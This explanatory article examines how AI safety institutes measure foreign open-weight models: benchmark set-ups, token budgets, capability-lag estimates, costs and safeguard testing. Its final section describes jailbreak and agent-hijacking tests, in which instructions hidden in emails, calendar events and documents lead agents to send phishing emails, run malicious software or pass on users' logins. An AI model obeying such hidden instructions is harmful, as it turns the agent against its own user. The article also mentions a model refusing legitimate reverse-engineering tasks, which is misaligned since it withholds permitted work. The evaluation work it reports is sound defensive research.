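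A bad match between model and scaffold can ruin a result. GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points out of 16 when Japan's institute first ran it on ExploitBench, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞 reports that the institute then examined the records and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that submits code for grading. It would have scored nothing on those tasks even if it had written working exploits. Only 6.4% of the exchanges contained a record of the model's reasoning.

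The institute sent GLM-5.3's earlier reasoning back with each new message, included the reasoning it received in the conversation, and explicitly turned on the reasoning mode. The model then called the grading tool 181 times instead of 19, and its score rose to 8.34, above Claude Opus 4.8's 5.22. Because the institute made all three changes at once, it couldn't tell which mattered most.

The institute found this fault partly because the first score, 0.61, did not match earlier reports of GLM-5.3's skill. If nobody had tested the model before, or if everyone had expected it to be weak, the score might have looked genuine.

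The main danger of making little effort with an unfamiliar foreign model is that the evaluators' set-up may handle it badly. Evaluators have often spent years adapting their tools to American models, sometimes with the developers' help. Using the same scaffold for every model doesn't remove the advantage this gives American models, even though it looks fair.

UK AISI acknowledges that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly ones that involved working out how a program operates without its source code, but AISI repeated the refused tasks until the model complied.

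AISI estimates that the loss is slight, but Japan's experience shows that such losses can be large. A low score is best treated as a minimum. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's institute makes the same point about open-weight models, whose users can freely change the prompts, tools and methods.

### Token budgets

An agent can keep working for as long as someone pays for it, so testers set a limit. For most of its agent tests, CAISI uses a weighted count of tokens:

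weighted tokens = output + (0.23 × unique input) + (0.02 × total input)

Output is everything the model writes. Unique input counts each piece of text once, however often the model reads it, while total input counts it every time. Total input is much larger because a scaffold usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. CAISI doesn't explain its percentages, but they probably reflect prices. Hosts generally charge less for input than for output, and even less for input they have recently processed.

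Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 4,000 tokens to the conversation. It will have read 400,000 unique tokens, but about 20 million in total. If it also wrote 50,000 tokens, the count is:

50,000 + (0.23 × 400,000) + (0.02 × 20,000,000) = 50,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 542,000

CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens for each SWE-Bench Verified task and 1 million for PortBench. This run would exceed the SWE-Bench Verified limit but not the PortBench one.

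Rereading makes up almost three-quarters of the total, and each step adds more to the total than the one before. At this rate the agent would reach 500,000 after about 95 steps and 1 million after about 140, so doubling the budget allows only about 50% more steps.

Budgets like this disadvantage models that reason at length or work in many small steps. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with maximum reasoning and kept the earlier reasoning in the conversation, which should help the model but also use up its budget faster. CAISI lists token budgets among the likely reasons its SWE-Bench Verified scores are lower than other evaluators'.

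Evaluators can check for this problem by raising the token limit and seeing whether the conclusions change. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then used its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. This is good evidence that the smaller budget didn't distort the comparison, although every model may still have scored below its best.

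Readers can't easily compare budgets between institutes, because testers measure them in different units. CAISI's ExploitBench runs allowed 300 messages per task, while Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes a limit of 1,000 tool calls for GPT-5.3-Codex. That model ran in OpenAI's scaffold with web search available, but the OpenAI models Irregular compared it with ran in Irregular's scaffold, so any difference between their scores could come partly from the set-up.

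### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 on two tests, ExploitBench and a simulated company-network attack called "The Last Ones", and presented the results as preliminary. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either test, so refusals don't explain its lower scores.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Its score therefore came entirely from the earlier stages of exploit development, which the percentages alone do not show.

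This 24% for GLM-5.2 differs from CAISI's earlier 21.4%, and the model has three other scores on the same benchmark. Two are Japan's, and Z.ai later published the third, 24.4%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

| Source of the score | GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first run (日本時事新聞) | 17.5% | One attempt per task, original settings |
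| Japan's institute, second run (日本時事新聞) | 21.0% | One attempt per task, corrected settings |
| CAISI | 21.4% | CAISI's own version of the benchmark, up to 300 messages per task |
| UK AISI / CAISI | 24% | Not described for this score |
| Z.ai (KrASIA) | 24.4% | Developer's own test |

The number of attempts may explain the difference. 日本時事新聞 reports that when CAISI later tested GLM-5.3, it gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the best result. If the institutes also did this for GLM-5.2 in the joint assessment, but CAISI had not done so in its earlier report, the score would have gone up. Neither institute says that this happened. Chance could also have contributed. CAISI gives its 21.4% a standard error of 0.9 points, and if the later score has a similar error, the gap is about two standard errors. K3 scores higher than GLM-5.2 on either figure.

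"The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build for practising attacks. It has about 20 computers and a chain of 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network and must reach the end of the chain without human help. Each attempt has a limit of 100 million tokens.

K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole chain in one of its ten attempts. That attempt raised the average, since the other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average. UK AISI / CAISI report that four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, and that the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

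Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's reliability. A model that succeeds once in ten tries could have a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable model.

Failed attempts are harder to interpret. When GLM-5.2 stalled on the same range, UK AISI noted that its progress alone was not enough to tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A better scaffold might help a model that loses track of its plan, so a stall can also result from poor elicitation.

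The range is also easier than many real targets. It has no defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. Its designers made sure that a route to the end exists. UK AISI / CAISI conclude from K3's one success that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The test does not measure how K3 would do against a network whose owners were watching for intruders.

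## Comparing the model with others: months behind and cost

Evaluators often compare a new foreign model with the best ones available by its capability lag, the time between its release and the earlier release of a leading model of equal measured ability. If the lag is eight months, a leading developer released a model about as good eight months earlier. This gives a minister or a network defender a comparison that a score on one test doesn't provide.

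Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. Both results can be right, since a model can lead in one subject and trail in another. An estimate of the overall lag depends on which subjects the evaluator includes and how much each one counts.

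### Combining many tests into one score

CAISI combines its results with a version of item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats the models as students and the test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and its chances improve as its ability rises above that level. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. Tasks that few models solve get a high difficulty.

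With this method, CAISI can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough of the tasks overlap. The calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, although the results table lists only nine. CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 explains that some older benchmarks stay in the calculation to connect new models with old ones.

CAISI publishes each ability as a number of points, on the same kind of scale as chess players' Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 1. To compare two models on the same task, a reader needs only the difference between their points:

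ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

In May 2026, CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which is about a 93% chance of solving it. The table shows the same calculation for the other models and for harder and easier tasks.

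| Model | Points | On a task V4 solves 10% of the time | On a task V4 solves 50% of the time | On a task V4 solves 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 8% | 43% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 26% | 76% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 61% | 93% | 99% |

A 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For a model that succeeds half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 10:1, and the probability of success rises from 50% to 91%. People often confuse odds with probability. A caption in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, which can't be right for a model that already succeeds half the time.

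The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5.5's score doesn't mean it is 58% more capable than V4. Real tests mix easy, medium and hard tasks, and strong and weak models get similar results on the easiest and hardest ones. GPT-5.5 led V4 by no more than 39 percentage points on any test in CAISI's table.

The formula assumes that a single ability determines a model's chances on every kind of task. V4 doesn't fit this assumption well. Its points imply that it should do worse than Opus 4.6 on every task, but it scored higher on all three mathematics tests. The 76% in the table is therefore a kind of average across subjects, and a poor prediction for mathematics.

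### From points to months

CAISI converts points into months by plotting each model's score against its release date and drawing one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. A model counts as leading if it scored higher than every earlier model from its country. In the CAISI report on GLM-5.2, the lines start with OpenAI's o1, because leading models began to support reasoning at that point. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which is how much later the Chinese line reaches the same score.

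The figures for V4 show roughly how this works. V4 scored about 800 points, and CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so GPT-5 should also have about 800. GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 in April 2026, a rise of 460 points in eight months, or about 58 a month. V4 also came out in April, 460 points below GPT-5.5, so at that rate it was eight months behind.

CAISI gives V4's score a margin of error of 28 points, which is only about half a month at that rate. The choice of tests can change the lag by much more. CAISI shades the area around each line on its GLM-5.2 charts to show which other straight lines would fit the data at 95% confidence. The shading doesn't account for the possibility that progress is uneven or that other tests would give different scores.

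The gap in points between models can grow a lot without changing the lag in months. V4 was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, which came out in February, and 460 behind GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's release more than doubled V4's distance from the best model in the table, but V4 still matched a model from August 2025.

The lag measures how long ago an American developer released a model as good as the Chinese one, so it doesn't predict when a Chinese model will catch up with today's best American one. UK AISI similarly warns that its own estimates don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

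### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek compared V4 with American models on benchmarks it chose for its technical report. According to CAISI, those results made V4 look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. In its own tests, CAISI found V4 level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both sets of scores could be accurate because the tests were different.

The table shows where V4 did better and worse than Opus 4.6. The GPT-5 scores come from CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, because the results table for V4 doesn't include GPT-5.

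| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | V4's lead or deficit in points | GPT-5, from the earlier report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | −17 | Not listed |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% | −16 | Not listed |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32%, partly estimated | 46% | −14 | Not listed |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | −5 | 63% |
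| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | −1 | 87% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 | Not listed |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | +2 | Not listed |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 | 92% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 | 92% |

Three tests account for most of V4's deficit, and DeepSeek's report included none of them. On the other six, V4 scored close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. A reader who saw only those six results would probably have agreed with DeepSeek.

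Contamination could explain part of this pattern, because PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles aren't public. It can't easily explain the hacking result, because CAISI describes CTF-Archive-Diamond as a public benchmark. That benchmark consists of 285 difficult challenges from an Arizona State University training platform. V4 may simply be better at exam questions than at unfamiliar puzzles and long agent tasks.

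The comparison with GPT-5 is hard to check. V4 scored higher than GPT-5 on all four tests with scores for both models, including by 11 points on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two reports, so these differences are approximate. If the two models are equal overall, GPT-5 probably did better than V4 on some of the remaining tests, but the table doesn't show GPT-5's scores on them.

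Another weakness of V4's hacking score is that CAISI ran only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges and used item response theory to estimate the results on the rest. This method estimates the model's ability from the tasks it attempted, then predicts its chance of solving each of the others. The prediction is reasonable if the attempted tasks are typical and a single ability explains the results. CAISI doesn't say how many challenges V4 attempted. This was the only hacking test in the results table, so the evidence for one of CAISI's five subjects is partly estimated.

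#### Objections and CAISI's reply

CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, however many tests it contained. The table has three mathematics tests but only one each for hacking and abstract reasoning, so each of those two tests counts for much more than any one mathematics test. V4 also got two of its worst results on them.

A rough calculation from the table's percentages puts Opus 4.6 ahead of V4 by an average of 4.8 points if all nine tests count equally, and by 7.7 points if the five subjects count equally. CAISI's full calculation is more complicated and includes older tests, but its weighting probably increased V4's estimated lag. The weighting is still defensible, because three similar mathematics competitions shouldn't count three times as much as hacking. But another evaluator could reasonably give abstract puzzles less than a fifth of the total.

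Outsiders can't repeat the private tests, so they have to trust CAISI on two of the three results that matter most. They could check the third more thoroughly by running V4 on all 285 CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges, which would replace CAISI's estimate with a measured score.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reads CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap between American and Chinese models, but points out that the gap has stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. It also suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The two charts use different tests, so they don't have to agree, but their disagreement is a good reason not to treat the widening as established. In its text, CAISI describes the American lead only as "roughly 8 months".

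CAISI responds to the charge of selective testing by saying that it committed to its whole set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It gives no date or document for the commitment, so readers can't verify it. If CAISI did commit in advance, it couldn't have dropped tests on which V4 did well. But an evaluator that has tested earlier Chinese models may already know where they are weak and can choose its tests accordingly.

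The commitment also doesn't cover how CAISI presents the results. One of its charts places the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside those from CAISI's set on which V4 lagged. The chart explains the disagreement well, but it leaves out CAISI tests on which V4 did as well as the American models. The eight-month estimate includes those tests, so it is a better guide than the chart to how far behind V4 is.

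V4 was close to the newest American models in science and mathematics but well behind them on hacking challenges, PortBench and abstract puzzles, so neither "two months" nor "eight months" describes the gap on every kind of task. A company that wants help with mathematics could reasonably ignore the eight-month figure, but it matters more to a company choosing a model to run long programming jobs.

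### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, whereas UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones and studied only hacking. It matched GLM-5.2 and V4 with the closed models that performed most like them and counted the months between their releases. It concluded that the two open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

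The main evidence comes from 70 short tasks, which AISI used instead of its full set to compare the results with earlier ones. Of these, 18 are for people with technical training but little security experience, 25 for those with one to three years in the field, 19 for those with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, although eight tasks are too few to say much about expert work. AISI matched V4 with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, instead reads AISI's chart as placing V4 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was eight months older than V4, so the true lag could be somewhat longer than five months.

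The simulated attack on a company network showed longer lags. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. On average, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model at hacking even then, so V4 was more than seven months behind on this test. That is outside the range in AISI's headline. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

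The four-month lag also doesn't show how far ahead the newest closed models were. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the 32-step attack. The figure is accurate for the short tasks, but it could make GLM-5.2 sound nearly as dangerous as the best closed models of the summer.

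AISI's claim that the gap has narrowed depends on internal evaluations from 2025, which put the gap at six to ten months. AISI hasn't listed the models or scores behind that range. The new range overlaps with it and covers only two models. The short-task results support some narrowing, since four and five months fall below the earlier range, but the network results don't, because seven months falls within it.

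### GLM-5.2 and later estimates

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. This six-month lag is two months shorter than the one CAISI found for V4. CAISI calculated hacking ability separately and matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. UK AISI found the same match using different tasks, which makes the hacking result more convincing.

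The fall in the lag from eight months to six isn't good evidence that Chinese models were catching up. CAISI's results table for GLM-5.2 no longer included ARC-AGI-2, the test on which V4 had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most. CAISI had also added ExploitBench, for which it had no V4 score. Recalculating V4's lag on the revised set of tests would have made the two figures easier to compare.

The two Chinese models' individual scores differ only slightly. Their results on SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench are within the margin of error of each other. GLM-5.2's largest lead was 7.3 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4's score was partly an estimate. CAISI is therefore right to say only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release.

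Using Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The four-month estimate for GLM-5.2 comes from a different test, so the longer lag doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 was a step backwards.

| Source | Model | Months behind | Compared with | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
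| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | American models | Five subjects |
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 5 | Closed models | Hacking |
| UK AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 | Closed models | Hacking |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | American models | Overall ability |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 | American models | Hacking |
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | About 4 | Closed models | Hacking |
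| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 | Closed models | Hacking |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Closed models | Hacking |

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The article adds that the lag for Chinese models could grow to nine months if American restrictions slow their developers. The nine-month figure is a prediction, so it shouldn't be listed among the measured lags.

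Some analysts report the gap as a percentage. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found Chinese models trailed American ones by 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9% in May. The newest DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. Converting that difference into months requires knowing how long the leading developers took to get from 81.1 to 83.4.

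Percentages also vary greatly between tests. Weeks after Mint's article, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on Artificial Analysis's index, a gap of 28%. By then, newer American models had come out, and Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. The 3% and 28% figures are therefore not evidence that Chinese models suddenly fell behind.

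### Why the comparison model decides the cost finding

The two American evaluations of DeepSeek reached opposite conclusions about whether its models cost less to use than American ones. In September 2025, NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to perform at a similar level across 13 benchmarks. TechRepublic identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and says that the calculation included retries and the use of tools. In May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

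In NIST's summary, the heading for the 2025 finding states that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". The plural is misleading, since the figure compares one DeepSeek model with one American model. MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* (2025) also wrongly states that DeepSeek cost 35% more. If one product costs $65 and another costs $100, the first is 35% cheaper, but the second is 54% more expensive.

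CAISI explained how it chose the comparison model for V4. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That model was close to V4 in ability, scoring 749 points to V4's 800 with overlapping margins of error. But excluding the more expensive models also ruled out the comparisons in which V4 would look cheapest.

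UK AISI compared costs with the closed models that had performed most like the open-weight ones at hacking, and it found much larger savings.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5-mini (NIST) | The American model cost 35% less on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini (CAISI) | V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (UK AISI) | $0.28 and $12.50 per task; V4 cost 98% less |
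| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 (UK AISI) | $6.12 and $15.17 per task; GLM-5.2 cost 60% less |

V4 was therefore about as expensive as a small American model and about 45 times cheaper than a large one. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a customer looking for the cheapest model of a given quality, and AISI's to someone who wants to know how much cheaper an attack has become since the time when only closed models could carry it out.

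The kind of work also affects the cost. At the prices CAISI used, V4 cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for input the service had recently processed and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50 respectively. The table applies these prices to two invented jobs, assuming that both models use the same number of tokens.

| Job | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
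| A long agent task: 400,000 tokens of new input, 19.6 million of repeated input and 50,000 of output | $1.15 | $2.00 |
| Summarising a long document: 100,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output | $0.18 | $0.08 |

V4 is much cheaper for the agent, whose input is mostly repeated, but more than twice as expensive for the summary. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so a low price per token can still lead to a high bill.

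To compare costs, CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, and AISI only those that both solved every time. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, since the models did the same work. But it leaves out spending on failed attempts, which can be a large part of the bill for a less reliable model. CAISI also excluded PortBench, because its cost method couldn't handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2, because the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems. Its comparison therefore omits V4's costs on two of V4's weakest tests.

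The Israeli company A Security ran a test that measured cost per confirmed flaw, which includes the cost of unsuccessful work. Seven models searched for flaws planted in web applications the company created for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw and GLM-5.3 cost $10.49. The closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85, so GLM-5.3 was slightly more expensive than the cheapest of them. The test included no Anthropic models, and the costs covered only part of the system.

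None of these figures measures the cost of running a model on one's own servers. UK AISI used the developers' advertised prices even though it ran the open-weight models elsewhere, and CAISI used DeepSeek's prices although it ran V4 on its own cloud servers. Prices can also change within weeks. AISI estimated that a V4 attempt at the simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost $1.19. At the prices CAISI used in May, those tokens would have cost at least $1.45, so AISI must have used a lower price.

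## Testing safeguards and resistance to attack

Developers train safeguards into a model so that it won't help its user harm other people. Resistance to hijacking protects the user, whose agent might otherwise obey a stranger's instructions. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. The results of safeguard tests also depend heavily on how the tester words the request. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contains four separate measurements, and a headline that calls a model "unsafe" may be based on only one of them.

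| Measurement | Test material | What CAISI counts | How CAISI grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of plainly malicious requests | 30 hacking requests, each a single message; a private set of sensitive biology questions | Replies that comply fully; relevant details in each reply | Other language models judge compliance; a separate rubric for each question lists the details |
| Refusal under public jailbreaks | The same requests, with the most effective public jailbreak for each model (chosen from 30 in the hacking test) | The same | The same |
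| Help with agent tasks that carry no malicious wording | 10 ExploitBench tasks | Messages completed before the model refuses or a filter blocks it, up to 300 | Not described |
| Resistance to agent hijacking | A simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents | Scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's task | Not described |

### What the scores leave out

The 30 hacking requests cover planning attacks, writing exploits and other harmful code, sabotage, and getting past common defences. In each request, the user states a malicious or unauthorized purpose, because attackers and defenders often need the same technical help, so refusing is clearly right only when the purpose is bad.

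CAISI doesn't count a partly helpful reply as fully compliant, so it also measures the percentage of relevant keywords in each reply. This can reveal useful information in a reply that looks like a refusal. Neither measure shows whether the advice would work. CAISI states that its biology test covers compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts against the model as much as an equally detailed correct one.

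With only 30 requests, each reply moves the compliance rate by 3.3 percentage points. A model that refused all 30 could still have a true compliance rate of almost 10% on similar requests.

In the agent test, the number of messages is more informative than the number of refusals, because a model that refuses after 150 messages may already have done much of the work. But a high message count doesn't mean that the model succeeded, so readers need the capability score too.

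### The DeepSeek results of September 2025

NIST reported that R1-0528, which it called DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. The two accounts probably draw on different sets of requests or ways of counting, since 94% falls just outside the first range.

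NIST's announcement gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures. The omission matters little for the jailbreak result, because even 30 requests would be enough to distinguish 94% from 8%.

In tests of agent hijacking, NIST reported that agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. That ratio would be the same whether the DeepSeek and American rates were 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. When the American rate is close to zero, one or two extra hijackings can also change the ratio greatly.

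Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* gives one pair of actual rates from the full report. Attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or other information, in 48% of cases, but never got GPT-5 to do so. A ratio can't express this difference because GPT-5's rate was zero. In other simulated attacks, hijacked agents downloaded and ran malicious software or passed on the user's login details.

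R1-0528 may have looked more secure than V3.1 partly because it was a weaker agent. In CAISI's later table of results, R1-0528 solved 45% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified and V3.1 solved 55%. An agent that often fails at its user's tasks will probably fail at some of the attacker's too. Reporting how often each agent completed its ordinary work would help readers judge how much of its apparent resistance came from a lack of ability.

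### Mixed results for GLM-5.2

Ten months later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and got more complicated results. The model refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests, both without a jailbreak and with the public jailbreak that worked best on it. The jailbreak also tended to make the model's replies less detailed, so an attacker who used it might have got more cooperation in a few cases but less useful information overall.

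CAISI tried 30 jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 and reported the result for the most effective one. This was a harder test than the one behind DeepSeek's 94%, which used one common technique. The two tests may have used different requests, so the results don't show exactly how much better GLM-5.2 did, but the difference in methods doesn't explain its better result.

GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the 10 exploit-development tasks. Because there were so few tasks, it might still refuse up to about a quarter of similar ones. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when nothing in the request sounds malicious. Someone who wants an exploit can leave out the reason. Z.ai may not have meant GLM-5.2 to refuse such work, since defenders also write exploits to find out which flaws are dangerous.

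GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI keeps the questions private, which is sensible for this subject, but this means outsiders can't judge how dangerous the answers would be.

None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI concludes that the model is "probably more robust" against hijacking than other open-weight models.

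### Why the best attack matters more than the average

For the hijacking test, CAISI collected 31 attack texts from public sources. It tried them with four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. For each of the 12 combinations of task and hiding place, it chose the attack that worked best on the model and reported how often the chosen attacks succeeded.

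Reporting the success rate of the most effective attack can give a much higher figure than averaging across all attacks. If one attack hijacks an agent in 62% of scenarios and the other 30 never work, the average success rate is 2%. An attacker would use the one that works, so 62% is a better estimate of the danger. The best result also tends to rise as a tester tries more attacks, so a "best of 31" figure isn't comparable with an average or with the best of five.

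Choosing the best of many attacks can also overstate how well that attack works, because some attacks will do well by chance. CAISI avoided this by using one set of scenarios to choose the attacks and another to measure them.

A zero on this test is stronger evidence than an average of zero on a few attacks. But all 31 attacks were public, and a developer can train a model to ignore known attacks, so the result may have the same weakness as a high score on a public benchmark.

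#### Attacks made for one model

Testers develop an adaptive attack against a particular model and revise it after each failure. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows how much more often such attacks can succeed. CAISI tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces where an agent encounters hidden instructions while doing a legitimate task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on others, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings they weren't designed for.

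CAISI then found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have brought the rate to almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because of this variation and partly because sending a harmless email to a stranger does far less damage than running a malicious program.

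CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with adaptive attacks, using software that searched for attacks suited to each model. After each attempt, CAISI recorded the success rate of the best attack so far. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Adaptive attacks are closer than public attacks to what a determined attacker would do, but this test was much narrower, with one malicious task hidden in one place and five separate searches for each model. The evidence that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other open-weight models is therefore broad for public attacks but limited for adaptive ones.

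Human attackers find weaknesses that automated searches miss. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, although the number of successes varied sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was less common. A tester who has just downloaded an unfamiliar model could therefore start with attacks that have worked on the most resistant existing models.

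### What other testers found

Independent tests show that safeguards differ greatly among Chinese models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) measured how often five models gave harmful replies to the same kinds of request with and without jailbreaks. Its jailbreak scores vary in steps of 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that each score is an average over several jailbreaks rather than the result for the most effective one.

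| Model | Harmful replies to direct requests | Harmful replies under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.33% | 18.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.00% | 2.40% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.33% | 0.73% |

The two DeepSeek models have nearly the same name, but one gave harmful replies under jailbreaks almost five times as often as the other. Kimi K2.5 did far better than its predecessor. A finding about "Chinese models", or even about one developer's models, can therefore be wrong for the model a company is considering.

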